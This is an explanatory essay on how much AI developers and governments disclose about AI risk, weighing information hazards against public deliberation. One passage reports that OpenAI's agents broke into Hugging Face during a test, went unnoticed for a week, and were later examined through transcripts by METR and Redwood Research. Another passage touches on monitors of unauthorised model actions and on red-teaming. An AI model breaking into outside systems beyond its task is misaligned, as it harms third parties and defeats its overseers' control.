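# Public scrutiny and secrecy in the governance of AI risk

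## What can be disclosed about AI risk, and why some of it is withheld

Public scrutiny of AI risk is the effort by people outside AI companies and governments to find out what dangerous things an AI system can do, what its makers have done to reduce the danger, and who decided those measures were enough. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold much of the evidence. They run the tests and choose much of what everyone else learns from the results.

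In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced such a choice over an unreleased model named Astra. Its tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. It described its new security measures only by category, such as isolated testing environments and stronger encryption for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Government agencies and a few AI safety organisations were to see more, because OpenAI planned to test the model with them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House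 official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay the release. The announcement does not mention telling rival developers separately, so they appear to have learned of the finding when the public did.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, disclosed that Astra met the threshold and included some of the scores behind that conclusion. During testing, Astra had also found two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI left the details out of the post and was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

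### Transparency and participation

Transparency means giving information to people who were not party to a decision, while participation means giving people outside the deciding body a say in it. Each can exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse because an uninformed public is poorly placed to make decisions.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example of transparency without public control over decisions. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the evidence on each model's dangerous capabilities, the measures taken against them, and the company's reasons for believing that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the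 company will build or release. The board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that its own systems add relatively little to dangers that other companies' systems pose anyway. Outsiders can read the public version of the report and criticize its reasoning in print, but they have no vote on the decision.

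People can take part in a decision even when some information is withheld. Courts keep some facts from jurors, who still decide the verdict, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, counts jury impartiality among the purposes for which societies deliberately cultivate ignorance. Voters likewise choose the government while their individual votes stay secret. Anthropic's trustees are a weaker example from AI. When their approval is required, they share in a decision whose grounds the public sees only in redacted form, but they are part of the company's governance and hardly members of the public.

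A company can publish many documents without giving anyone a say in its decisions, and the public can still take part in a decision when a document that informs it is kept secret.

### The kinds of information at stake

"Information about AI risk" covers at least nine different things, and the case for publishing is stronger for some than for others. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 statute reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), is a convenient guide to current practice. It directs some kinds of information to the public and others to the state.

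Training data is the material from which a model learns. A bill summary hosted by CalMatters, a California news organisation, describes an existing state law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of the data they used, but not the data itself. A model's weights are the model itself in portable form, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but does not require anyone to publish the weights.

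Test results can inform the public for years, but test questions may lose their value once they circulate, because a later model may be trained on them and score well from memory. Testers call this contamination. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing benchmark of hacking skill, and OpenAI, worried about contamination, built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had been disclosed more recently. That test relied more on the flaws being recent than on secrecy, since they were already public. But a test kept in-house stays uncontaminated for longer, which gives developers a reason for secrecy that applies to almost nothing else they hold.

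Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help and stop a model from exceeding its authority. Security arrangements protect the developer's own systems, above all against theft of the weights. Both can be described in a way that helps the public without helping an attacker much. For example, OpenAI reported in a post that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's own collection of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore gave way on about one in twelve of them, before any further filters were applied. The post does not include the requests.

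During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged this on 21 July and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), promised further details once its investigation was complete. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though from 2027 the Legislature and the Governor will get an annual summary with names removed. The law also defines such incidents narrowly. A break-in that injured nobody and cost less than a billion dollars would count only if the model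 had deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

The public learns least about how developers use models internally. Developers run their newest models in-house, sometimes well before release. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months, and the Office must restrict it to staff with a specific need to know. Anthropic has gone beyond these requirements by committing to publish an analysis within 30 days if a model in internal use poses much greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed.

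The last item on the list is the rules developers and governments use to make decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines the "critical" threshold, has been public since December 2023. SB 53 requires large developers to have such a framework and to publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. The federal government's position was less settled in the summer of 2026. Axios reported that the Trump administration had briefed selected companies on a process for reviewing models before release, and that the companies still had open questions about who would review the models, how long it would take and what would count as a sufficient national risk. These rules seem the easiest item to publish, because a threshold describes what a company will do and gives an attacker almost no useful information.

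### Information hazards

The danger in disclosure is usually called an information hazard. Bostrom defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sets false information aside because many of its dangers are obvious. Some people use the term only for knowledge that hurts the person who learns it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, calls this a misuse and points out that the most worrying cases involve harm to other people. The group also stresses that a hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe.

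Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and four of his forms matter most here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once someone has thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, a well-prepared team can work out the rest, and demonstrating that such a bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed. An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. Anyone who wishes to do harm has a vast number of methods to search through, and a discussion that singles out the potent ones shortens the search. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to information. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's memoir, which Bostrom calls "rather dull", and it became a bestseller. A template hazard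 comes from a pattern that others copy, as when a firm imitates a competitor's processes or organisational structure, or when a child picks up the manners of a bad role model.

Redaction, the removal of passages before publication, works well against data hazards but hardly at all against idea hazards. When OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, it published no attack method, but every rival laboratory and hostile government could still infer that such a model was within reach.

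Anthropic had faced the same difficulty four months earlier, when it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. For many of the flaws not yet repaired, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the details that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. The hashes kept those details secret, but attackers, as well as the defenders Anthropic wanted to warn, could still learn from the announcement that an AI model could find such flaws. To give defenders a head start, the company opened the model to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

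Bostrom catalogues information hazards without assessing how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, and he says explicitly that information can be hazardous without needing to be kept secret. In many cases, he writes, the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous. When partial information causes the harm, publishing more may be the remedy. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

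He ends with two opposed responses and does not choose between them. One is to think harder about which fields of knowledge to promote, and to involve outsiders and democratic processes because scholars favour their own subjects. The other is an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. He observes that perhaps the strongest argument for that commitment is itself an information hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the norm of truthful reporting. Convergence Analysis recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody can point to a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the term "information hazard" to whole fields such as biology.

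### Four reasons for withholding

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards covers harm to a firm whose competitor learns its methods and to a person whose embarrassing secret comes out. A company could therefore correctly call an unflattering test result an information hazard even if it had no good reason to withhold it. It helps to distinguish four reasons for withholding information.

Developers may withhold information about AI risk for four reasons. The first is that disclosure could endanger others, as publicizing an unrepaired software flaw would. The second is the security of the developer's own systems, which an intruder could attack more easily with a plan of the defences. The third is commercial value. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows redactions that protect technical details of its models and training methods. The fourth is embarrassment, which no company gives as a reason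 but which matters because damage to a reputation can cost a firm billions. It is not always a bad reason. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, in which publishing detailed transcripts seemed to stifle dissent and lower the quality of debate.

SB 53 includes the first three reasons and omits the fourth. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Anthropic's list is similar but adds personal privacy, and it is not exhaustive, since the company introduces it with the words "include but are not limited to".

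In practice the reasons for withholding information are hard to separate, because one document usually describes a model, its tests, its defences and its failures together. A page about the system that monitors a model for unauthorised actions could help an intruder avoid the monitor and a competitor copy it, and might also reveal how much the monitor missed. Decisions about who gets access to a model can also involve both security and commercial reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, because OpenAI did not want to empower attackers, and that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This commercial interest makes OpenAI's own word weaker evidence of how much restriction the hazard requires, though it does not show that the hazard is invented.

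OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is for outsiders to know why information was left out. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI admitted that it did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Yet the 37-page report leaves out the prompt that its researchers gave the agents. The prompt might help someone reproduce the behaviour, or it might show that the researchers had invited trouble. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not have thought it important. OpenAI did not answer her question about the omission, so any of these explanations is possible. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events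 of 7 to 13 July. The activities that led to the breach began in May, and the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of them.

How long a developer withholds a fact, and from whom, can help show why it is withheld. A software flaw becomes less dangerous once it is fixed, and Anthropic promised to reveal the details of its hashed flaws then. A trade secret keeps its value until competitors catch up. A developer can also tell maintainers about a flaw without making it public, or show a trade secret to a regulator who must keep it confidential. Tiered access applies this idea by giving the public, vetted experts and regulators different levels of detail. A company that is withholding something embarrassing, however, may be especially reluctant to tell the regulator. If a developer will not show a fact even to a reviewer sworn to confidentiality, danger to the public is a poor explanation,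 though each additional reader does add some risk of a leak.

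## The case for open data and public deliberation

Some campaigners, scholars and officials argue that anyone who withholds information about AI should have to justify it. They want developers and governments to publish what they know by default and to give ordinary people a say in the decisions that follow. Much of their confidence comes from Taiwan, where volunteers and ministers have tried this approach on other subjects for more than a decade.

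### What Taiwan opened

g0v (pronounced "gov zero") is a community of Taiwanese volunteers who rebuild government websites. Official addresses end in .gov.tw, and anyone who replaces the letter o with a zero reaches the volunteers' version. Audrey Tang, who came out of this community to become Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador, described the method in a Tokyo talk of July 2026, of which archive.tw (2026) carries a transcript. When volunteers dislike an official product, such as a government dictionary, they copy it, improve the copy and give up their copyright in the result. Officials then face pressure to take the better version back at the next round of procurement. Free hosting keeps each attempt cheap, so failures cost little.

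Volunteers from g0v also built vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws in public. Its best-known case is the 2015 consultation on Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Participants wrote short statements about how Taiwan should treat the service and voted to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They could not reply to one another, which made it harder to start quarrels. Software called Polis grouped voters with similar answers and showed everyone which statements drew support across the groups. Those statements shaped the agenda of a livestreamed meeting, where officials, Uber, taxi drivers' associations and scholars debated the issue. According to TIME, the government eventually incorporated the public's recommendations into its policy. The consultation dealt with facts such as fares, licences and insurance, which could be published without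 giving anyone the means to cause harm.

As minister, Tang extended the practice to meetings. Staff often recorded them and published transcripts on the ministry's website, where TIME's interview with Tang also appeared. The practice allowed some secrecy, as when Tang spoke in the autumn of 2023 with James Hairston, who led international policy at OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI* opens with the terms. The ministry would publish no recording, both sides would edit the transcript, and Hairston could remove anything he considered sensitive, including his own questions. Readers still learn far more than they would from most meetings between a minister and a company, but OpenAI decided for itself what was sensitive, and Tang did not ask for reasons.

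Taiwan applied its method of public deliberation to AI in a 2024 assembly on scam advertising. Fraudsters were running online advertisements with deepfakes, synthetic images or recordings that impersonate real people. Tang recalls that the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what Taiwan should do, then chose 447 people from those who answered to match the population statistically. They met online at 44 tables of about ten. An AI system at each table showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A table could put forward a proposal only if everyone there could live with it. A Taiwanese language model then combined these proposals into one package, which 85 per cent of the assembly supported and the others said they could accept. Legislators from several parties backed it, and Tang says that impersonation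 advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

Tang, who reports that result, has a stake in it. In an interview on AI governance in *Democratization*, Tang (2026) goes further and says that deepfake advertisements have disappeared from Taiwanese social media. Even if the lower figure is accurate, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the deliberation and how much from the resulting law, since the same law might have had the same effect if a minister had drafted it alone. The assembly's clearest contribution was probably to the law's passage, which by Tang's account took about four months from the assembly to the final vote.

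Requiring everyone at a table to consent also has a drawback. It screens out the most drastic proposals, which Tang counts as a merit. That seems harmless when the subject is scam advertising, but if the question were whether to halt the training of a dangerous model, the rule would favour a middle course even when a drastic one was right.

### Four arguments for openness

The moral argument is that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in whether to run it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, makes this argument in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). She observes that a July 2026 statement, in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI, mentions society only once, as a beneficiary. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises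 a speech in which the organisation's leader, Claudia Chwalisz, said that experts can tell a society what is possible, but the public has to decide what is desirable.

American public opinion gives the argument some urgency. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls and found that between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the range is a poor measure of how strongly people feel, but there was a majority in all five polls while the Trump administration was rejecting calls for a slowdown.

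This argument concerns what people are owed, so it would hold even if the public decided no better than experts. For the same reason, it supports less disclosure than its proponents sometimes ask for. People who bear a risk have a claim to information relevant to the decision, and much of what a developer withholds, such as the working details of an attack, may not be relevant. The argument also doesn't settle who should be invited to deliberate. Tang reports that Taiwan now holds assemblies for each category of AI risk and draws on people harmed by that category of system, who are a different group from a random sample of the country. For a risk such as an engineered pandemic, the two groups would differ little, since nearly everyone is exposed.

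One practical argument for openness is that outsiders find errors that insiders miss. Tang says bugs become easier to deal with when many people are watching. Landemore offers better evidence, from an experiment with AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its outputs were less biased than those of the model that followed Anthropic's in-house principles. But this was a single experiment, the company took part in it, and it concerned values, where ordinary people can notice faults without special access. It gives little reason to expect that the same people would find a flaw in a laboratory's network security.

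Openness is also supposed to check concentrated power. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the European civic movement Eumans objects that "a handful of companies and two governments" set almost all the terms on which AI is developed. Chwalisz adds that the firms building AI hold most of the knowledge regulators would need, and so help write their own rules. In *Democratization*, Tang worries that poorer countries will get computers and nothing else. Tang argues that a country has only "distributed the terminals" if it owns its servers but runs a model governed from Silicon Valley or Beijing.

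The g0v record shows how such a check can work and why it is hard to repeat. A ministry has reason to listen to volunteers who can build a better website over a few weekends. Outsiders cannot do the same with a frontier developer's best model, because they would need its weights to copy it and expensive computers to run it at scale. Without something like open weights, they can criticise the developer but cannot compete with it, which helps explain why Tang, in the Tokyo talk, welcomed the July 2026 statement in which companies and other organisations called open weights a path to safety.

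The remaining argument is that openness can build trust, because people are more willing to rely on something they can inspect. In the Tokyo talk, Tang argues that competent care includes letting the people who receive it check how it works. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes Americans' loss of confidence in both AI and the institutions that manage it. It also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over both the federal government and the industry to set limits on AI. That finding only partly supports the argument, since it suggests that many people would be content for someone they trust to do the inspecting. Inspection can also lower trust, and sometimes should, as with OpenAI's admission that it was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

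### Opening AI to outside testers

Tang wants AI developers to follow the model of cybersecurity instead of nuclear non-proliferation. Non-proliferation lets almost anyone take part below a certain concentration of uranium, and almost nobody above it. Cybersecurity practitioners assume that every system has flaws and that someone will get in, so they hold drills and pay outsiders who find flaws. They also report each flaw to the maker before making it public, a custom known as responsible disclosure.

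For AI, this means what Tang calls open red-teaming. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and developers now do much of this work themselves or hire others to do it. Tang would have the leading laboratories test one another's models before release and invite the public to look for new ways to abuse them, much as software firms invite strangers to hunt for bugs. Tang also told OpenAI that the laboratories needed a neutral body to which they could all report flaws, comparable to the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It would have to receive reports without exposing trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone part of the way, pledging in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Those evaluators are specialists whom the companies admit, so the pledge does not open testing to the public.

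Tang wants civil-society groups to do this testing. In *Democratization*, Tang calls centralised oversight a bottleneck, because no ministry can watch millions of AI agents at once, and argues that co-operatives, charities, advocacy groups and mission-bound companies should act as auditors and red-teamers. The proposal is vague about funding. A volunteer can improve a dictionary in the evening, but a serious test of a frontier model takes specialists and a great deal of computing, and groups that depend on the developers for either would struggle to stay independent.

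Tang argues that open source can allow more collaborative work on safety if it has a supporting ecosystem with responsible disclosure and joint red-teaming, but that it "does not inherently guarantee greater safety". Tang also writes that security and openness can reinforce each other "when the problem is defense-dominant", meaning that defenders gain more than attackers from what both learn. The example is a scheme to detect synthetic images of child abuse, in which medium-sized platforms turn their findings into descriptions that identify nobody and share these with one another. Sharing helps because the information is about the abuse, and each platform that receives it becomes harder for abusers to use.

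Both qualifications affect how widely the Taiwanese evidence applies. Deepfake scams happened in public, to people who could describe them, and Tang says that Taiwan prefers to discuss such present harms rather than future extinction. Tang was less dismissive with OpenAI in 2023, and spoke of preparing for "existential threats six years in the future". Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a danger that has not occurred and whose details could help someone cause it.

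### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Landemore has proposed bringing the public into that kind of decision too. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) places assemblies on AI, with members chosen by lot, in a tradition that runs from Swiss open-air meetings to participatory budgeting in Brazil. It calls for deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. By August 2026 Landemore feared there might not be time, and she redesigned the plan in three tiers so that something would be in place if time ran out.

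Chatbots would run the first tier. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month, and within months they could ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The answers would form an interim draft, broken down by region to keep real disagreements visible. In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. National and local assemblies, with referenda where possible, would then feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace all the earlier work. Landemore expects the United Nations to convene it. The result would not be legally binding but would gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

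She concedes that the first tier has serious faults. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, and the models that summarise their answers have values of their own. She cites *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models were often more extreme than the average person. The companies whose conduct is in question would also control the instrument. She replies that early constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This reply is weak because those corrections took generations, while the document is meant to settle matters within a few years.

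In September, Landemore (2026) narrowed the question to speed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Tang. The essay starts from the fact that several heads of AI companies had just agreed that the frontier should advance more slowly, yet the race continued. It explains this with the stag hunt from game theory. If every hunter keeps to his post, the party brings down a stag and eats well for days, but if even one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only when he doubts the others. The essay argues that a laboratory or a country would likewise rather have a shared slowdown than a risky lead, and races because it expects its rivals to.

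A simple calculation, which the essay leaves out, shows how doubt about rivals can prevent a shared slowdown. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth *s* to a laboratory, racing alone is worth a smaller but certain *h*, and holding back while a rival races is worth nothing. The laboratory gains by holding back only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will hold back is above *h*/*s*. If racing is worth half as much as a shared slowdown, that chance must be more than 50 per cent. Five rivals who are each 85 per cent likely to hold back, independently of one another, will all do so only about 44 per cent of the time, so the laboratory races even though each rival is fairly reliable.

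Assurance is therefore needed, and Landemore and Tang argue that it requires both verification and a witness whom every party believes. Embedded evaluators could provide verification, but evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The proposed citizens' assembly would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of both the laboratories and national governments, and deliberate on the pace of frontier AI.

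The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government values being ahead more than it values a shared slowdown, then *h* exceeds *s* and no assurance will change its choice. President Trump, whom Hendrix quotes, told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds more like that preference than like doubt that others will cooperate. The assembly would also have to be credible. If its seats followed population, roughly one in six members would come from China, and Washington would have to believe that they could speak freely.

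Landemore's August plan does not mention security-sensitive information. The omission matters little there, because people can say what AI should never do without seeing test results. Pace is harder to deliberate about, because whether a slowdown is urgent may depend on how close a laboratory's unreleased model has come to some dangerous ability, and the laboratory has reasons, some of them good, for keeping that evidence to itself. The September essay's division of labour suggests one way around the problem. The evaluators would inspect the systems and report whether a laboratory was keeping to its pace, and assembly members could work from the report. The members would then have to trust the evaluators, as everyone else would.

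The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. The campaign group Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and the campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In 2026 the campaign published a white paper, sent recommendations to the organisers of the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and held workshops to design a toolkit that any community could use to run its own assembly. So far it has worked on how people should deliberate, and no decision-making body has committed to following their conclusions.

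### Who uses what is published

Publishing information gives everyone the right to read it, but some people are much better placed to do so. Michael Schudson, a scholar of journalism, notes that open hearings of legislative committees mostly serve groups that can pay a lobbyist to sit through them, and concludes that publicity "is not in itself democratic". Rival developers, investors' analysts and law firms are probably the closest readers of a developer's long safety report, which parents worried about their children's chatbot are unlikely to open.

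The history of open data strengthens the objection. Chwalisz, who supports public participation in AI, points out that AI companies have scraped Wikipedia, academic archives and government portals to train models that a few of them control. Citizens' groups had opened much of this material to spread knowledge. Some institutions have responded by putting their material behind paywalls. Drawing on the work of the data-governance scholar Stefaan Verhulst, Chwalisz now favours governed access over default openness, so that contributors share in the benefits and communities help decide who may use the data. Part of the movement has therefore accepted the objection about data.

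For decisions, supporters propose assemblies of people chosen by lot. Chwalisz argues in Denizen's *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz* that these people have no campaign to finance and no re-election to think about, so a lobbyist has much less to offer them. The assembly also brings evidence to its members and gives them time to discuss it, help that ordinary readers of a published report don't get. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They considered more than 50 proposed recommendations and approved 35.

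Those residents put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each. Lobbyists are paid for such work. An assembly that pays nothing will lose people who cannot give up a shift or find child care, and those who remain will be better off than the population they are meant to represent. Payment is therefore part of the reply to the lobbyist objection, and it matters more as an assembly asks more of its members. In Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier proposes that 100 Americans serve for two years, after three months of briefing, to choose among rival "constitutions" for AI models, which almost nobody with an ordinary job could do without a salary.

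Under the same plan, interested parties could still influence the assembly. AI experts from government and industry would compile the briefing materials, and developers would supply some of the constitutions. Members would choose freely, but from a list that interested parties had helped to write. A lottery protects an assembly's membership from such influence, but its agenda and witnesses need separate protection.

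Selection by lot also leaves out nearly everyone. Tang acknowledges in another transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs that even an assembly of 10,000 would exclude most of the world, and would add local meetings open to all. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on temporary assemblies and should study the lasting publics through which people act together. An assembly has usually disbanded a year later, but a union or a patients' association can still be there to ask what became of a recommendation.

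### Consultations that change nothing

AI companies have asked the public for its views several times, with little result. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never grew close to what the company's reach could support. In 2022, Meta held online deliberations on harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, followed by two smaller forums on generative AI. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public principles worked, but in January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with help from the model and some outside experts.

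Chwalisz finds that in all these exercises the companies set the agenda, the results do not bind them, and the samples are narrow. She asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever amount to democratic oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated search for legitimacy. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, writing in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, studied online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. They warn that government platforms too can produce a great deal of engagement and no influence unless an institution has committed itself to act.

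As a remedy, supporters propose fixing the deciding body's duty before anyone is consulted. Tang calls this an engagement contract, under which people should know in advance how their words will affect whom, and where. Tang would also limit in advance what a government may do with the result, so that even a popular vote for censorship could not lead to it. Landemore asks governments for official standing, public money and a commitment to act.

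Her two precedents suggest how much the form of the commitment matters. Ireland held a referendum in 2018 on the central question from its assembly on abortion, and voters changed the constitution. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered, but his government diluted or dropped many of them. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests as a further safeguard that an assembly could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. A government that expected such a review would find it harder to let a promise lapse quietly.

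A body with a duty to respond to an assembly's recommendation can still reject it, provided that it gives reasons. On taxis or scam advertisements, having to give reasons is a real constraint, because anyone can read and criticize them. But a developer or ministry that rejected a recommendation on a dangerous AI system could claim that its reasons were too dangerous to publish, and the assembly would have no way to check.

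## The case for withholding hazardous details

A developer that says its reasons are too dangerous to publish is sometimes right. Many safety strategists, who study how to avoid catastrophes from very capable AI, would withhold a small class of facts, chiefly working details that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or break into systems that a society depends on. They argue that some true information makes mass harm easier, that nobody can undo its publication, and that one attacker may be enough to cause the harm. They conclude that anyone who wants to publish such information should first have to show that doing so is safe.

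### Cheap harm and irreversible publication

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, explain how information can make it easier to cause harm. An attacker may lack money, time, equipment or the practical skill that scientists seldom write down, and the right information can substitute for one of these. The paper compares a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less useful while many others are missing and the hardest piece to find is the most useful. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can help with serious harm, could produce such a piece if its transcripts showed the model guiding a user past the step that stops most people.

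Publishing a finding is irreversible because other people keep copies, so a group may do better to withhold a hazardous one until it knows more about the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a finding would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years, with a 5 per cent chance of also enabling a disaster with a harm of 1,000. Publishing now has an expected value of 50, which is the 100 in benefits minus an expected loss of 50, so it is better than never publishing. But if a year of study would settle whether the finding is dangerous, the group could wait and publish only if it was safe, for an expected value of 95 per cent of 90, or about 86. If the group learned nothing during the year and published anyway, the risk would be the same and the expected value would drop to 40.

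The number of attackers needed depends on the weapon. Lewis and colleagues point out that only a large, state-like organisation can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, while one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Where one person is enough, if a million people read a set of instructions and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing them, the probability that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Publication matters less when the plausible attackers are few and highly capable, because they probably know the fact already or could work it out. The case for withholding is strongest for facts that a lone attacker could use but would be unlikely to discover.

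Campaigners for open data place the burden of proof on whoever withholds information. Safety strategists reverse it for potentially hazardous details because withholding a harmless fact wastes some of its benefits, whereas publishing a catastrophic one could kill a great many people. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty about a hazard as grounds for caution. But this reversal is workable only for a small class of facts. Much biological knowledge has both good and bad uses, and a rule that covered every conceivable misuse would cover much of medicine. Lewis and colleagues suggest a narrower test, under which information is high-risk only if it gives an attacker a significant ability to do harm beyond what is already widely available. Some information that meets this test may still help defenders more than attackers, and the balance differs from field to field.

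### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups know the same dangerous fact, any one of them can also make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think that publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. All of the scientists want the common good, but the most optimistic one has in effect decided for the group, and the most optimistic estimate in a group is usually too high. This is similar to the winner's curse in economics, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

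If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous finding safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose ten groups hold the finding and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. If publication required at least six of the ten to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 0.015 per cent.

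Requiring unanimity would go too far, because the curse also works in reverse. If the finding is harmless and each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, a rule that lets any one group block publication will suppress it 65 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where a single pessimist's veto can block something that the others rightly favour.

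These figures change when the groups' errors are correlated. If all ten rely on the same adviser and always err together, the dangerous finding is published 10 per cent of the time under either rule, so the vote achieves nothing. Partial dependence is more realistic. Suppose that a shared source of advice is misleading one time in ten, and that each group then has a 55 per cent chance of judging the dangerous finding safe, against 5 per cent at other times. Each group is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. The chance that at least one publishes falls from 65 to about 46 per cent, but the chance that six or more make the mistake rises from 0.015 to about 5 per cent. Correlation therefore makes the curse milder and the vote far less reliable. Leading AI developers hire many of the same people and read the same threat assessments, so a poll among them would probably be less reliable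 than a poll of the same number of independent groups. A reviewer with a different background might add more than another laboratory.

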